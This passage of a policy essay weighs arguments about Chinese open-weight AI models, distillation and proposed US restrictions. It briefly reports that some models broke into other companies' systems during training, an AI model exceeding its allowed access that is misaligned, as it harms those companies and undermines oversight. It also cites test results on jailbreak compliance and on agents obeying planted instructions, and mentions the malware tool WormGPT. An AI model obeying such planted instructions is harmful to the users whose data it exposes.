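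The second advantage was data, which Chinese industry produces in large amounts. Xu argued that Chinese labs also had the Chinese internet nearly to themselves, because OpenAI and others had chosen to stay out of that market. He acknowledged that censors keep deleting parts of the Chinese internet and that companies such as Tencent block outsiders from their users' posts.

A year later, after visiting most of the leading labs, Xu withdrew much of this claim. In Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, he wrote that China has no data advantage in training frontier models, although it has one in fields such as manufacturing. American labs buy training data from companies that pay engineers and consultants to write and grade examples, and China has no comparable industry. One team told Xu's group that it had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality too poor to be worth the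 money.

The third advantage was a habit of openness. Chinese labs are close to universities, where academics normally publish their work. At Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, researchers must spend time at companies to be promoted. In March 2026 Xu gave a longer history in Interconnected's *Chinese Open Source*. Between 2008 and 2013 Alibaba replaced expensive IBM, Oracle and EMC systems with cheap servers and free software. Volunteers then taught Chinese developers how to run international projects, and start-ups such as PingCAP built businesses on such projects. Huawei published much of its software after US sanctions cut it off from American suppliers in 2019. The industry ministry began to promote open source seriously only in 2021.

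This history supports Xu's claim that the government followed the developers. It also shows that companies usually had a commercial reason for openness, whether to save money, attract customers or survive sanctions, so they may become less open if those reasons disappear. Xu says Chinese labs began publishing models partly because they were behind and wanted to weaken the leaders, as Meta did with Llama.

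### Shared building blocks and duplicated data centres

Xu and Stoica also argued that openness saves effort. A lab that publishes its weights or a faster training program gives every other lab a building block, which Stoica calls an "artifact". American labs work in secret on much the same problems, so each has to solve them separately. Xu cited an estimate that six large American companies would spend $365 billion on data centres in 2025, and he suspected that a good part of this spending was redundant.

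The estimate can't show how much was duplicated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of their capacity, and data centres that serve different customers don't duplicate each other. Sharing a model also saves research but not chips, because every company that wants to run the model still needs its own chips. Xu accepts that Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and DeepSeek will keep building separate infrastructure.

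Cheng's notes show how much duplication remains in China. According to Huxiu, hundreds of labs hire away each other's researchers and release new models monthly, and people in the industry call this "involution", competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. Published weights may help each lab catch up faster, but they don't stop the labs from all making the same product.

### Distillation from American models

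Some Chinese labs also rely on closed American models. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the results (Fudan University, 2026).

Xu attributes this to a shortage of data. The three accused labs are all independent, whereas Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can train models on data from their own shops, videos and devices. Independent labs therefore distil to get examples quickly, especially of the step-by-step reasoning that stronger models use to solve problems. His explanation fits the accused labs, but Anthropic did not name Z.ai or StepFun, which are also independent. Xu concedes that the big companies may also be distilling without having been caught.

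Distillation is also common in the United States. Nathan Lambert's *The distillation panic*, in Interconnects, quotes Elon Musk answering "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert thinks the way the Chinese labs get access is a bigger problem than distillation itself.

The economics of free models depend on how much labs gain from distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. If Chinese open models got most of their ability from Claude or GPT, their low prices would depend on research that Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers had paid for, and progress would slow once those companies blocked access. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation helps most with abilities that a lab has no training process of its own to develop. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026,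 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, and Lambert concluded in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation had contributed relatively little to it. He inferred this from the model's results, since Moonshot doesn't publish its training data. Xu expects a complete block to set Chinese labs back only temporarily, because data suppliers would appear in China once labs were willing to pay.

### What Chinese labs sell

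The labs that publish weights also sell access to the same models, and Xu thinks they are getting better at selling it. When the free AI agent software OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, Moonshot and MiniMax were among the first to offer a hosted version that needed little setup, the kind of convenience Xu had advised founders to sell. He also argues in Interconnected's *Chinese Open Source* that free models help Chinese companies expand abroad, where many customers distrust them, because developers can judge the technology for themselves before paying. MiniMax now gets more than 60% of its revenue from abroad, according to Huxiu.

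Kimi K3 shows the strength and the weakness of this approach. Moonshot priced it well below the best American models, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported, and sold subscriptions to it before releasing the weights. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away, but those companies collected the fees.

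Some labs have responded by giving away less. Moonshot and Z.ai have begun to add revenue thresholds to their open licences, according to Huxiu. Meta did much the same with Muse Spark Open. Alibaba has kept its flagship Qwen models closed since June 2024 while publishing smaller ones, according to the blog Own Your Mind (2026). ByteDance also keeps its flagship model closed. Its Doubao assistant has 300 million users, so the company has less need to attract users with free models.

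Shareholders may push other labs the same way. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) reports that MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in January 2026 and that Moonshot plans to do so. In his July 2026 letter, Xu expects a long tail of open models, many of them Chinese, to spread AI as Android phones spread mobile internet access, with each developer doing "fine" but earning less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Even this may be too optimistic about the labs, since many Android phone makers earned thin margins or left the market while Google profited from the search engine and app store on their phones.

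## Would restricting open models make the United States safer or stronger?

The success of cheap Chinese models has divided Washington over whether Americans should be free to use them and whether American labs should be free to publish their own. Xu has defended open technology in US policy debates since 2020, first software and chip designs and later AI. He argues that restrictions would weaken American companies, help China and make AI less secure.

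### Xu's case from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Xu and Jordan Schneider, who writes the newsletter ChinaTalk, published an article in Wired while US policymakers were developing an industrial policy to compete with China. In the passages that appear in ChinaTalk's *American Industry's Future Depends on Open Source Tech*, they argued that supporting open source would help the country more than giving Intel a few billion dollars. They acknowledged that foes can use open technology as easily as friends can, but thought openness suited American strengths.

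By October 2023 Xu was arguing against restrictions on open technology. Members of Congress wanted the Biden administration to limit RISC-V, an open framework for designing chips that is popular in both the United States and China, and The Atlantic had reported that the Commerce Department was considering limits on future open models such as Llama. Xu accepted some restrictions aimed at China, and had supported banning TikTok "if proven guilty". But he predicted on Interconnected that limits on open AI models would make China's models look better than they were, and might lead China to focus its talent and money on real advances. His example was the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip that Huawei had launched despite US controls.

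This forecast was never tested, because no such limits followed. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models instead of restricting the models. Chinese labs went on to make the leading open models even without US limits. US sanctions did push Huawei towards open source, but they had cut it off from its suppliers. Limits on Llama would instead have denied Chinese companies a free American model that they were already using.

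Xu returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an article he wrote with Nathan Lambert. President Trump had just signed an executive order on reviewing AI models, and the government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced ones. Xu and Lambert feared that the government would restrict open models next. They published the article in Lambert's newsletter after many media outlets declined it.

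### Would a ban help American companies?

The economic argument against a US ban has three premises: open models serve American start-ups and schools, a ban can't remove them from the world, and other countries would respond to a ban by adopting China's open models.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Xu and Lambert write that American companies working in coding, law and other fields use open models, including Chinese ones, because they can't afford Anthropic's or OpenAI's prices. Fortune (2026) names the coding start-up Cursor among the companies turning to open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell computer scientist who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a lifeline for academic research.

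Xu put the second premise most bluntly in 2023, when he wrote that regulating access to open source "cannot be done". This is true of weights that people around the world have already downloaded. But the government could stop an American lab from publishing a new model, since nobody outside the lab would have a copy yet. It could also make Chinese models much harder for American businesses to use, even with the files still online, because most cloud companies would not risk breaking the law to host them. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

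Even an effective ban on using Chinese models could do harm. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warns that researchers elsewhere would keep improving the models while Americans fell behind, and that American security researchers would find it harder to examine software everyone else was using.

The order against Anthropic gives the third premise some support. The order kept the company's Fable model off the market for 18 days, and Xu wrote in his July 2026 letter for Interconnected Capital that Z.ai's open GLM model became prominent during that time. This suggests that customers turn quickly to Chinese models when Washington makes an American one unavailable. However, Fable is a closed model, and the episode is weak evidence about the effects of a rule that only stopped Americans from using Chinese models. Such a rule would leave American open models available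 abroad and might increase demand for them at home. The premise is more convincing for a ban that also covered American open models, because that ban would leave Chinese models as the main free choice.

### What the figures measure

Xu argued that open source is too widespread to regulate, claiming that "96% of all software is already open source". The figure probably comes from Synopsys' *2023 Open Source Security and Risk Analysis Report* (2023), which found some open-source code in 96% of the 1,703 commercial codebases Synopsys had audited. A codebase is all the code that makes up an application, and it counted if it had even one open component. Open source made up 76% of the code in these codebases. Most of the audits were for mergers and acquisitions, so they may not represent software in general. The 2026 article's claim that more than 90% of software was "built on" open source is closer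 to the evidence.

That article also credits open source with more than $8 trillion in economic benefits. The figure probably comes from a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. According to The Decoder, they estimated that rewriting all widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the total would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses the software had to write its own version.

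The larger number is a replacement cost that assumes each company would write the software again itself if open source did not exist. That is unlikely, because many companies would buy the same program from one seller. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, considers the paper fundamentally flawed, though helpful in parts, and notes that the Linux Foundation sponsored it. Neither figure measures the value of open-weight models, because both cover ordinary software.

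### Are open models more secure?

Xu and Lambert argue that open models are usually safer because more engineers can examine them, fix the software that runs them and train out unwanted behaviour. They add that a company can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to anyone else.

The point about data is stronger, and it applies to Chinese models too. But the largest models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.7 trillion parameters, according to Fortune (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would take up about 1.35 terabytes of memory. Many companies will therefore rent K3 from a cloud provider, which will receive their data, though they can choose an American one.

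The argument about inspection relies on the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A programmer can find a faulty line of source code and send everyone a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Outsiders can test how the model behaves and train it further, but they may miss a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that the comparison with open-source software misleads policymakers, because an AI system also depends on data, weights and hardware, and opening each one has different benefits and risks.

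People often leave known flaws in place even when they can read the code. Of the codebases Synopsys checked for security problems, 84% contained at least one known open-source vulnerability and 48% contained a high-risk one.

Openness also helps people who want to make a model more dangerous. If engineers can train a model to stop censoring its answers, others can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Nobel and colleagues cite WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails that criminals built on the open model GPT-J. Developers also can't recall an open model once they publish it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable when the government ordered it to, but Moonshot can't remove copies of K3 from other people's computers.

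Supporters of open models accept much of this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Microsoft, Meta and others also signed, acknowledges that modified versions of a model are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. It adds that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

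Recent incidents support the warning about closed models. Xinhua (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training. But this doesn't show that publishing the weights would have made those models safer. Artzi accepts that safeguards on closed models can fail, but compares releasing the weights to leaving a pistol on the table, and keeping them closed to locking it in a cabinet.

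Xu and Lambert concede that the security implications of open models near the frontier are "worth monitoring". That concession became important within weeks, when K3 came out. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. If open models follow that closely, governments can learn from tests of closed models what anyone will be able to download about half a year later. To prevent harm, the monitoring has to happen before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterward. Xu and Lambert don't say who should do it, or what should happen if a model turns out to be dangerous.

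### Government tests

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, while the American models complied with 8%. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely, on average, as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This limits the privacy argument, because an attacker could trick even an agent running on a company's own servers into sending out passwords.

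The results don't show that open weights caused the weakness. The American models in the evaluation included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, so DeepSeek's safety training may explain much of the gap. But even a good score applies only to the model as its developer released it, and users can change an open model afterwards.

The danger also depends on what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. The Decoder reported that K3's cyber capabilities were far behind those of frontier models in an independent British test. K3 would therefore be less useful to a hacker than its strong results on ordinary coding tests suggest.

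### Censorship in the model and in the cloud

Many Americans also worry that Chinese models will spread Chinese censorship. Xu addressed this in a January 2025 Interconnected post subtitled "Model censorship happens in the cloud". A company can run a filter on its servers that blocks or deletes a model's answers, and anyone who downloads the weights avoids that filter. But a developer can also train the model to avoid certain subjects, and the downloaded model will still avoid them.

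DeepSeek's R1 also had the second kind. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had further trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. This shows that the subtitle is too simple, but it supports the 2026 article's claim that engineers can train out censorship. A company that downloads the original model still has to know about the problem and either fix it or find a corrected version.

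### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights on 27 July. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of how well models build web interfaces, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

On 20 July Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes the options as limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure. The year before, the Commerce Department had examined putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use the labs' technology.

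Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed a ban the next day, and the industry letter followed on 24 July with 25 signatories. They made much the same case as Xu and Lambert about cost, competition and control over data, and asked the government for computing power for start-ups and researchers. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting legal action against unlawful copying. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that the letter did not mention China. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

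Some of them wanted limited rules. GitLab (2026) said it supported the freedom to publish and use open-weight models "subject to focused, risk-based safeguards".

In his letter of 22 July, before K3's weights were out, Xu said he did not yet know what effect K3 would have. He forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI would earn the most, with many open models alongside them, and called that future "desirable". Only a month earlier, he and Lambert had called those two companies a duopoly that charged monopoly prices. Xu apparently objects less to their profits than to a market in which customers have no open alternative.

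Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was much more hostile to a world dominated by open-weight models, which he said could lead to "full AI communism", Scientific American reported. Lambert noted in Interconnects, however, that Ball personally supports open models. Artzi objects on economic grounds that volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that train a model. Xu and Lambert call for more support for open source in America but don't say where the money should come from.

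### Who wants restrictions?

In his 2023 post, Xu blamed the proposed limits on regulatory capture, in which companies persuade the government to make rules that protect them from competitors. He accused makers of closed models of using fear of China and of advanced AI to lobby against free alternatives, with the help of ambitious politicians. His evidence was OpenAI's annual recurring revenue of $1.3 billion, compared with revenue of $28 million the year before. This revenue gave OpenAI a motive to seek protection, but Xu cited no lobbying records or draft laws to show that it had done so.

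The industry letter weakens the charge against OpenAI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed within days, even though they sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not sign. But signing a popular letter is easy, and a company that signs may still lobby in private. Anthropic's absence also doesn't prove that it wanted a ban.

Supporters of open models have financial motives too. Artzi suggests that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Xu's fund has holdings in chips and computing power, so it could benefit for similar reasons.

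### Policy since the letter

The administration's tone changed quickly. Notebookcheck reported that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was defending open models on the day of the letter, four days after the Axios report. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a plan for testing advanced models before release. According to Xinhua, the White House is asking developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but not American open-weight models unless a later one makes a leap in capability. The plan is voluntary, and it gives open-weight models the least attention before release even though nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

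By mid-October the government had not put Chinese developers of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that combines bans on government purchases, technical barriers to distillation and support for American open models. In November the administration issued rules to limit China's remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). These rules could slow the training of future Chinese models, but they don't stop Americans from downloading existing ones.
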